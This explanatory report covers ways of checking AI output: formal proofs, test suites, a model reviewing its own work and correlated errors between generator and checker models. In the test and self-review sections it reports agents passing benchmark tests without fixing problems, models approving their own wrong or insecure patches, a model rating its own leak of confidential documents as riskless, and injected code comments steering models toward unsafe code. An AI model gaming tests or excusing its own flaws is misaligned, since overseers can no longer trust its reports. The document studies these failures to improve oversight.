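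In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean had correctly verified the proof of that theorem, but the theorem did not yet support the announcement. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a problem that proof checkers do not check for.

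Both reviews suggest dividing the work between Lean and a human reviewer. Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody needs to recheck its steps to know that the formal statement is true. But someone who knows the field still has to read that statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

### Code that passes its tests

A formal proof covers every case in its statement, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone chose. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python charting library. Seaborn's curve-fitting function mishandled missing values, and the test for the fix covered only data in which x and y were both missing.

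Suppose a patch (a proposed change to the code) removes the blanks from the x column and the y column separately. With invented data in which y is always ten times x, it does this:

| | Recorded pairs (x, y) | Pairs the patch uses | Pairs it should use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | (1, 10), (2, 20), (blank, blank), (4, 40) | (1, 10), (2, 20), (4, 40) | (1, 10), (2, 20), (4, 40) |
| User's data | (1, 10), (blank, 20), (3, blank), (4, 40) | (1, 10), (3, 20), (4, 40) | (1, 10), (4, 40) |

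The patch passes the test, but on the user's data it pairs 3 with 20, a point nobody measured, and draws a curve through it without an error message.

Incomplete tests like this one are common enough to matter. The same paper cites a finding that AI agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software, without fixing the problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project to write stronger tests for the benchmark. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. But stronger tests can also reject good work. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to one solution.

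Tests don't cover some requirements. *SWE-Gate* (2026) collects 303 tasks in which a patch can pass the functional tests and still break a requirement set by a reviewer. In one case, a contributor to the Python library Pydantic added the requested feature in a way that changed a public interface. A reviewer objected that this could break other people's programs and suggested an optional parameter instead.

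The research organisation METR measured how often maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would reject AI patches that pass a benchmark's tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. Most of the AI patches had passed the tests, and the maintainers weren't told which patches came from an AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so the researchers scaled the AI results to that baseline. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed. Before it, they rejected between half and two-thirds.

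Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or damaged other code. Maintainers turned others down for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which matters less in a script that someone will use once. The AI models could not respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Failing a test was much more informative than passing one. Maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

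A maintainer's approval does not show that a patch works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up programs. Of 30 that maintainers had accepted, 18 achieved the intended speedup, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the change had any effect.

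Agents often write the tests as well as the code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) analysed 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit checks of the result. Such a test may still fail if the program crashes, but it will usually miss a wrong answer.

A team with a good test suite can accept far more code than people could read. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes how up to 64 Claude agents took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. The new version has over a million lines and is used in production. The team relied on a test suite with a million separate checks, along with the new language's compiler and AI review of every change. The suite existed before the rewrite, so the agents could not have shaped it to fit their code. A team without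 such a suite can at least run each new test on the code from before the change, where a test for a bug fix should fail.

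## When a model reviews its own work

Tests and proof checkers need an exact statement of what the output should be, and most reports and summaries have none. The easiest remaining check is to have the model review its own draft. The purchasing manager could ask the model to write the supplier report and rate its accuracy in the same reply, or ask in a later turn whether the report is right. The manager could also give the report to the same model in a fresh context, or use a model trained specifically to find faults in its own work.

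### Why a model may go easy on itself

A model can miss an error in its own work because it lacks the same knowledge that would have prevented the error. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models compare their own answers with those of other models, on questions where only one of the two answers was right. On maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Models favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

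This apparent favouritism probably arises mostly because the questions are hard to judge. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, and the judges often voted for that one too. On average, difficulty in judging the question accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments. The remainder varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own inferior answers 38% of the time, only 5 points more often than for other models' inferior answers. Gemma-2-9B voted for its own 44% of the time, a difference of 23 points. The cause matters little to someone relying on self-review, because the error passes either way.

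Models may also favour text that is familiar to them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced self-preference to predictable wording, and a model's own wording is predictable to it. The researchers removed wording from the comparison by having ten models score sets of 20 story elements, which the same models had picked from a shared list of 200 sentences. Most models gave their own sets higher average scores. The difference disappeared after the researchers allowed for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. This fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment had no matching test with ordinary text. In code review, *The Quiet Bundling* reports that agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and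 GPT-5.3 did not rate their own company's code more favourably.

A third cause is that a model may rate an action more favorably because the conversation shows it as the model's own, regardless of the output's content.

### The self-attribution experiments

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the output the same and changing where it appeared. In the baseline version, the output appeared in a user's message in a new session. In the self-review versions, it was part of the model's own reply, and the model rated it either in that reply or in the next turn. The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

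In one task, the models fixed software bugs and rated their patches for correctness out of ten, and the projects' tests determined which patches worked. AUROC is the chance that a random passing patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For GPT-5's patches, it was 0.99 at baseline, 0.92 when GPT-5 rated them in a later turn and 0.89 when it rated them in the same reply. GPT-5 therefore ranked about 1% of pairs wrongly at baseline, 8% in a later turn and 11% in the same reply. The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones.

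To test security review, the researchers planted fake notes from the project's maintainers in the code comments, encouraging unsafe programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, so all of them had a security flaw. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when reviewing its own work.

The computer-use tasks included 200 written scenarios with hazards such as phishing emails and fake technical support, and a simulated office in which a model could email confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new session, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction, where the model rated its own action as riskier, were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason in the code-security task did not consistently shrink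 the bias.

Merely stating who wrote the output had little effect. Prompts that attributed an insecure patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody usually produced average ratings within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Chae and colleagues found a small but consistent effect. All ten of their judges gave higher scores to sets of story elements labelled "your own selection" than to sets labelled as another model's, by an average of about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Story elements have no right answer, which leaves more room for a label to matter. Anthropic ran a similar test on its own models. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points out of ten, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed more bias. Hiding the author's name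 is worth doing, but moving the output to a new session probably matters more.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and only the bug-fixing task had an independent measure of which outputs were good. The effect was weaker and less consistent when models answered questions or judged essays. Its size in long agent sessions, or in models newer than GPT-5, is unknown.

### Why fixed examples overrate self-monitors

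Developers often test a checker on a stored set of outputs, usually from people or other models, because they can label the set once and reuse it. In the bug-fixing task, Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two self-review formats, as if it had written them, and its AUROC was 0.99 in both. A developer who ran only this kind of test would conclude that the formats do no harm. GPT-5 scored 0.89 and 0.92 on the same kind of patch in the same formats, because the patches were its own.

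The same error makes the approval threshold too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that failing patches in a stored test set score about 4 out of 10 and working ones about 8, so the team accepts anything that scores 6 or more. When the model later rates patches it has just written, it gives failing ones 6 or 7, and the team accepts them. The stored examples were labelled correctly, but testing on them could not reveal a bias that appears mainly when a model rates what it has just produced. In a fair test, the model produces new outputs and rates them in the same kind of conversation the team will use.

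### Attempts at self-correction since 2023

Early research on self-correction was mostly discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works with reliable external feedback or after training on a large amount of data.

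Some apparent successes of self-correction only improved the format of the answer. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes most of the measured effect of self-correction in small and medium-sized models to format changes that affect whether a marking program can read the answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports the same effect in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. Checking after the first answer corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format.

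Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it within the same reply. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. Over 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong one. Depending on the model, this checking took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. These figures leave out mistakes that a model fixed before reaching its first answer, so they understate how much these models correct themselves.

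Failure to correct an error could mean that the model doesn't know better, or that it does know but doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by placing the same planted error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Several models told that 1 + 1 = 3 would correct the user, yet leave the same statement alone in their own text. Tsui's measure of this "blind spot" is

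blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

One small reasoning model reached the right answer 90.6% of the time when a simple error was the user's and 46.2% when the error was its own. This relative drop in accuracy, 1 − 0.462/0.906 or 49%, is the model's blind spot. The average blind spot for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models had much of the ability to correct themselves but weren't using it. Tsui traced the cause to training examples, which rarely show someone making and then fixing a mistake. Models trained to reason had a small blind spot overall, and in some cases did better with their own errors than with the user's.

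The same effect appears inside an agent's reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a false step such as 5 × 16 = 96 from a model's own notes and presented it as a user's message, a tool's result or a stored memory. In ten of twelve experiments, models then explicitly rejected the step 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Final answers did not become more accurate, because the models had often worked out the right result silently. But a reviewer that silently works around an error gives no warning to the person relying on it.

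These experiments used planted errors, which overstate how much a change of role helps. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The blind spot therefore explains a small share of the errors that models leave uncorrected, and models may lack the knowledge to correct many of the rest. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a study by Li that is consistent with this. In that study, weaker models fixed their own errors more often than stronger ones, whose remaining errors were deeper.

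Recent models can benefit a good deal from reviewing their answers later, but they also change some correct answers to wrong ones. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra, 58 problems about choosing a design for a computer system. Each problem came with a simulator, a program that predicts how designs will perform. The researchers had altered it to make its recommendation wrong in half of the problems. The models made a choice and then reviewed it, three times per problem.

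| Model | Wrong choices corrected | Right choices spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 10 | +12 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 15 | +1 point |

Some of Sol's gain probably came from new evidence. Sol had opened the altered part of the simulator in only 4% of conversations by the end of the first turn, but in 80% by the end of the review. The review request also included an instruction to look for limitations in the simulator, which an ordinary "are you sure?" would not include.

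### The same model in a fresh context

A new session should remove the bias that comes from the conversation, which is why *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes it, but it does not give the model any new knowledge. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A new agent running on the same model then read each patch and estimated the chance that it worked. These agents could read the project's files but could not run its tests.

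| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The reviews in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were barely better than guessing, whereas fresh reviews in Khullar and colleagues' experiment were nearly perfect. Harder tasks probably explain much of the difference. Solutions to Kaddour and colleagues' tasks changed 107 lines in four files on average, and a model that cannot solve such a problem may also be unable to recognise a failed attempt. Seeing a plausible patch may also increase a reviewer's confidence more than its accuracy. The models predicted success at least as well before they saw any patch, though the differences were within the range of chance.

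Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped it catch more failing patches. In one task, a patch added a missing identifier to the list of data that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another function would still drop the identifier from the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Across all three models, a team that accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70% would have accepted 72% of failing patches after ordinary review and 45% after the search for bugs. The search cost about twice as much, and it did not help every model tell good patches from bad. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for both, so a team could have achieved the same effect by raising its threshold.

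### Training a model to check itself

Training on problems with checkable answers does not automatically teach a model to judge its own work. According to *FABSVer* (2026), it often leaves models overconfident. For example, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write a mathematical proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

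They first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A verifier could earn a high reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults, so they also trained a second checker to confirm that the reported faults existed. The model that wrote the proofs then had to attach an assessment of its own, and its reward was

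R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its assessment)

Accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the model's score for its own proof and the verifier's score. The table shows the reward when the format is correct and the assessment is of the highest possible quality.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
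| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model receives more reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, and the most for finding the fault and repairing the proof before it finishes. In the most intensive runs, a single model wrote many proofs of each problem, assessed each proof 64 times and revised the best ones. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition on which the best human score was 90. Experts marked the final proofs. Every problem the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 assessments, and on the others the model usually identified real faults in its own work.

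This is the best evidence that a model can learn to review itself, but the model learned to do so partly from mathematicians' scores. Each competition problem also contained everything needed to judge a proof, but a supplier report lacks some of the evidence needed to check it, and training in self-criticism cannot supply that evidence.

Training a model to check its own work can also improve its first answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes small models trained only to check their own solutions to maths problems. They solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better, with shorter reasoning.

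### Where self-review is useful

Self-review is most useful for improving a draft before anyone else sees it, and it works best on faults visible in the text itself. *The Calibration Floor* cites work in which self-correction helped on some tasks with constraints that a model can check, but failed on open reasoning. Whoever requests the review should use a fresh session and ask for specific faults. They should also compare the revised draft with the original, since a review can introduce errors.

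The number of faults that a model reports in its own work is a poor guide to quality. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), twelve models and an outside AI judge checked the models' output for unsupported assumptions about users. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate in its own output, 13%, but the judge found the highest rate there, 49%. Models that reported fewer such assumptions tended to have more according to the judge, though this pattern is uncertain with only twelve models. Some models may report more faults simply because they apply a stricter standard to themselves.

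A self-review could replace an outside review where errors are easy to undo and the organisation has measured how many of the model's own naturally occurring mistakes the review catches, in the same setup it will use in practice. For work like competition proofs, a specially trained model might meet that standard even on hard problems. For most other work, the evidence is against relying on self-review, and Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that running the review in a new session won't change that by itself. If the model runs a good test suite or opens the cited documents during its review, its approval can be much more reliable.

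## Measuring whether generator and checker share errors

The number of wrong outputs that get through depends on how often the generator is wrong and how often the checker passes its mistakes:

escaped errors = P(generator wrong) × P(checker passes the output, given that the generator is wrong)

If the generator gets 10% of its outputs wrong and the checker misses 20% of those errors, 2% of all outputs contain an error that the checker missed. The 20% miss rate already includes the effect of any shared errors if the team measures it on this generator's own mistakes. But teams often take the miss rate from another source, such as a vendor's benchmark or a set of planted errors.

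Han (2026) argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that a team must measure the checker's miss rate on the generator's own errors, because planted errors can have a different mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose the checker misses only 5% of easy errors, such as figures that do not add up, but 80% of hard ones, such as a plausible safety audit that never took place. If 80% of the generator's errors are easy and 20% are hard, the checker misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20% of them. Suppose also that hard subjects make up only 4% of the generator's work, but it gets half of that work wrong. Hard errors then appear in 2% of outputs, and errors of either kind in 10%. Testers who planted errors evenly across all the work would put only 4% of them in hard subjects, so they would measure a miss rate of 8%. They would predict that 0.8% of outputs contain errors the checker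 missed, when the true figure is 2%.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models approve their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and each then checked wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how easy each generator's errors were to accept, every model still favored its own wrong answers, with odds of approval 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A checker that approves half of other models' wrong answers would therefore approve 70% to 90% of comparable answers of its own. Hiding the wrong answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because the model gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time.

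### Why two checkers miss the same errors

A team that finds a 20% miss rate too high may add a second checker. If the second checker also misses 20% of errors, and its misses are independent of the first's, 4% of errors will get past both. If 10% of outputs contain errors, that is 0.4% of all outputs.

Now suppose the second checker misses easy and hard errors at the same rates as the first. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, 80 with easy errors and 20 with hard ones. The first checker passes 4 of the easy errors (5%) and 16 of the hard ones (80%). At the same rates, the second checker passes on average 0.2 of those 4 and 12.8 of those 16, or 13 in total. So 13% of errors get past both checkers, and 1.3% of all outputs are wrong but pass both checks, more than three times the figure for independent checkers.

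Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the general rule at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. They could usually assume that hardware components fail independently, but Eckhardt and Lee showed why the same assumption is wrong for software, even if the teams never communicate.

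Their argument starts from the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), which is the chance that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on it. For AI checks, x is a wrong output and θ(x) is the chance that a checker passes it. The derivation has three steps:

1. For one particular x, the two checkers err independently, so both pass it with probability θ(x)².
2. Across all wrong outputs, the chance that both pass is the average of θ(x)², written E[θ²].
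3. The variance of θ is, by definition, E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P(both pass) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

In the example, the mean is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.09, and adding the squared mean gives 0.13. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the right answer only when the variance is zero, that is, when every error is equally hard to catch.

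The error from assuming that failures are independent can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time, and two versions fail together 0.37% of the time. Multiplying the separate rates would give 0.0034%, about 110 times too low. Versions often fail together because, once the first has failed, the input is almost certainly one of the few difficult ones, on which the second is also likely to fail.

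The same rule applies to repeated runs of a single checker. Han points out that with each run, the remaining errors are increasingly the ones the checker tends to miss. In the example, 6.6% of the errors would get past all five runs, whereas multiplying the miss rates would predict 0.03%.

### Checkers that use different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the rule to versions that teams deliberately build in different ways. If methods A and B have different difficulties for the same input, then

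P(both pass) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive when errors that are hard for one method to catch tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. In the table, the first checker is always the one from the example, and each of the second checkers misses 20% of errors overall.

| Second checker | Misses of easy errors | Misses of hard errors | Errors both miss | Escapes per 10,000 outputs |
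|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same errors hard | 5% | 80% | 13% | 130 |
| Finds all errors equally hard | 20% | 20% | 4% | 40 |
| Finds the first checker's hard errors easy | 24% | 4% | 1.6% | 16 |

A program that looks up audits in a register might fit the last row, since it can easily catch an invented audit even in a well-written report. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, so a team would have to measure it. They also warn that a very different method can make the pair worse if it is much less reliable.

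Using different methods may reduce shared errors only slightly. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) examines formal specifications that models wrote from programming tasks. Among pairs of wrong specifications on one set of tasks, 25% had the same wrong meaning when both were written in the same formal language, compared with 22% when they were written in different ones. On another set, the share fell from 10% to 6%.

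Littlewood and Miller's formula also applies to a generator and its checker. Let θA be the chance that the generator gets an item wrong, and θB the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer to that item. In the planted-error example, the product of the averages is 10% × 8% = 0.8%. The covariance adds the other 1.2 percentage points, which the testers missed because they chose where to put the errors.

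### Four measures of shared errors

Phi is the correlation between two right-or-wrong records. If the two systems have error rates p₁ and p₂,

phi = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The two checkers that tend to miss the same errors are "wrong" when they pass a wrong output, so their phi is (0.13 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.56.

Researchers more often compare two models' answers to the same questions, because public leaderboards already record those answers. A common measure is agreement when both are wrong, which is how often the models give the same wrong answer to questions they both miss. If each question has four options, two models that choose at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

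Error consistency comes from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image-recognition programs with people. It takes the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and subtracts the share expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two systems' errors were independent, the expected share of items that both get right or both get wrong would be a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets error consistency between two equally accurate systems as how often one would have to copy the other's result, if it otherwise performed independently. A value of 0.56 corresponds to copying 56% of the time.

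Goel and colleagues developed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that also takes account of which wrong answer each model gives. It has the same form as error consistency, but its observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give to each. Its expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

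where k is the number of options and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right one. If a model reports only its answer, that answer counts as having probability 1.

The table compares two invented pairs of models on 100 four-option questions. Each model gets 60 right.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Same wrong answer | 24 | 10 |
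| Phi | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Error consistency | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 80% | 33% |
| CAPA | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Phi and error consistency do not distinguish these pairs, but the difference matters if one model marks the other by comparing their answers. It would approve 74 answers in Pair 1, 24 of them wrong, and 60 in Pair 2, 10 of them wrong.

Agreement when both are wrong has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how often both are wrong. Two models that are both wrong on only one question in a thousand can score 100% if they give the same wrong answer to it. The measure is also useless for yes-or-no verdicts, because two wrong verdicts always match. Even with more options, random choice may be the wrong baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the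 same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. CAPA's formula for chance agreement also assumes that wrong answers are equally tempting.

Phi and error consistency can be misleadingly low when two models differ in accuracy. If one model errs on 5% of items and another on 40%, phi cannot exceed 0.28, even if the second model makes every one of the first model's errors. When errors are rare, a low phi can also accompany a large increase in joint failures. Two checkers that each miss 2% of errors, with a phi of 0.1, will miss the same error about six times as often as independent checkers would.

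Two checkers may agree because they miss the same errors or because they raise the same false alarms, and a single agreement figure calculated over all their verdicts mixes the two. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) therefore treats agreement measures as a preliminary screen and uses labelled decisions to calculate separate correlations for good and bad items.

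Figures for pairs cannot show how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three checkers each miss half of the errors and every pair has a phi of 0. The share of errors that all three miss could be an eighth, a quarter or zero. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this limitation in general and tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems (only 17 problems), while the estimate based on pairwise correlations was 2.1%. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted in 1985 that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together.

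Papers also use "error correlation" for different quantities. On the maths problems, Chen obtained an average phi of 0.53 but a tetrachoric correlation of 0.78, which treats each right-or-wrong result as showing whether a hidden continuous score passed a cut-off. Comparing two papers therefore requires knowing which measure each one reports.

### What the large comparisons found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, covering over 350 models. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third expected by chance. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

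Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and, on HuggingFace, for architecture and size. Some pairs agreed unexpectedly often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them.

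Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as an answer key for the other models. These judges inflated the scores of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. They also marked down stronger models for right answers that the judges had missed. The inflation was often greater for models from the judge's own company. This simplifies judging, since a real checker reads the output and may notice a fault even in an answer it would have given itself.

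Goel and colleagues tested judges that did read the answers. Nine judges scored free-text answers from 39 models, and the researchers used separate multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since a good model gives more right answers and also resembles a good judge. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

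Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models. Harder questions did not seem to explain the trend, because similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. None of this shows that similarity causes lenient judging. To show that it does, they say, researchers would need to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

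Two models may fail together because a question is hard for everyone or because they share something more specific. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to separate these explanations for 18 models from six families. For each pair, they measured a question's difficulty by the failure rate of the other 16 models. They then predicted how often the pair would fail together if only difficulty linked them, and gave extra weight to unexpected joint failures on easy questions. Models acting as judges tended to be more lenient towards models with which they shared more failures that difficulty didn't explain, with a correlation of about 0.5 on a separate set of questions and 0.44 on maths problems.

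This adjustment can help a team find out why a checker is lenient, but it should not be used to estimate escaped errors. An error that escapes because it is hard for every model does as much damage as one that escapes because two models had the same training.

### Current models

The models in both 2025 studies are out of date, but newer ones still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68), and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the three models' votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Five small open-weight models,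 which anyone can download, were right 66% of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

Using a different company's model made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one. Their difference in accuracy cannot explain all of that drop, because it would still allow a correlation of about 0.5. But a low correlation doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge that made mistakes at random would also have a correlation close to zero.

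Chen found a similar pattern among 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of benchmarks, phi averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Some of this apparent overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose two judges each err independently on 6% of yes-or-no items, and 2% of the labels are wrong. When both judges are right on a mislabelled item, the key marks both as wrong, so their measured phi would be about 0.21 rather than 0. This effect grows as judges become more accurate, so it could account for part of the correlation among frontier judges. Label errors were not the main cause of the shared error in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on rough numerical estimates. An audit there flagged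 5.5% of the answers as possible mistakes, and removing those items changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

Overlap also varies by task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether agents' work met written criteria. On average, the errors two models shared made up 16% of all the errors either made on research tasks, and 21% on coding tasks. By the same measure, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found an average overlap of 52% between language models that classified political documents. Two checkers that each err on 30% of items would overlap by 18% if their errors were independent, so the 16% and 21% figures may be close to chance if the three models erred that often.

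It is harder to tell whether shared errors are still increasing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement beyond chance was 0.06 between two 2024 models and 0.18 between two 2026 models. However, more of the 2026 models were large and closed, and agreement with human readers rose at a similar rate. Part of the increase may therefore come from models getting better.

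### A procedure for a few hundred outputs

Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each model-judge pair against ground truth, which a team can do with a few hundred labelled outputs. The numbers below are for the example with 400 outputs.

1. Draw the outputs at random from the generator's real work. People label each one right or wrong against the sources, without seeing the checker's verdict.

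2. Run the checker twice on every output, each time in a fresh context, with the prompt, documents and tools that it will have in use. Keep both verdicts.

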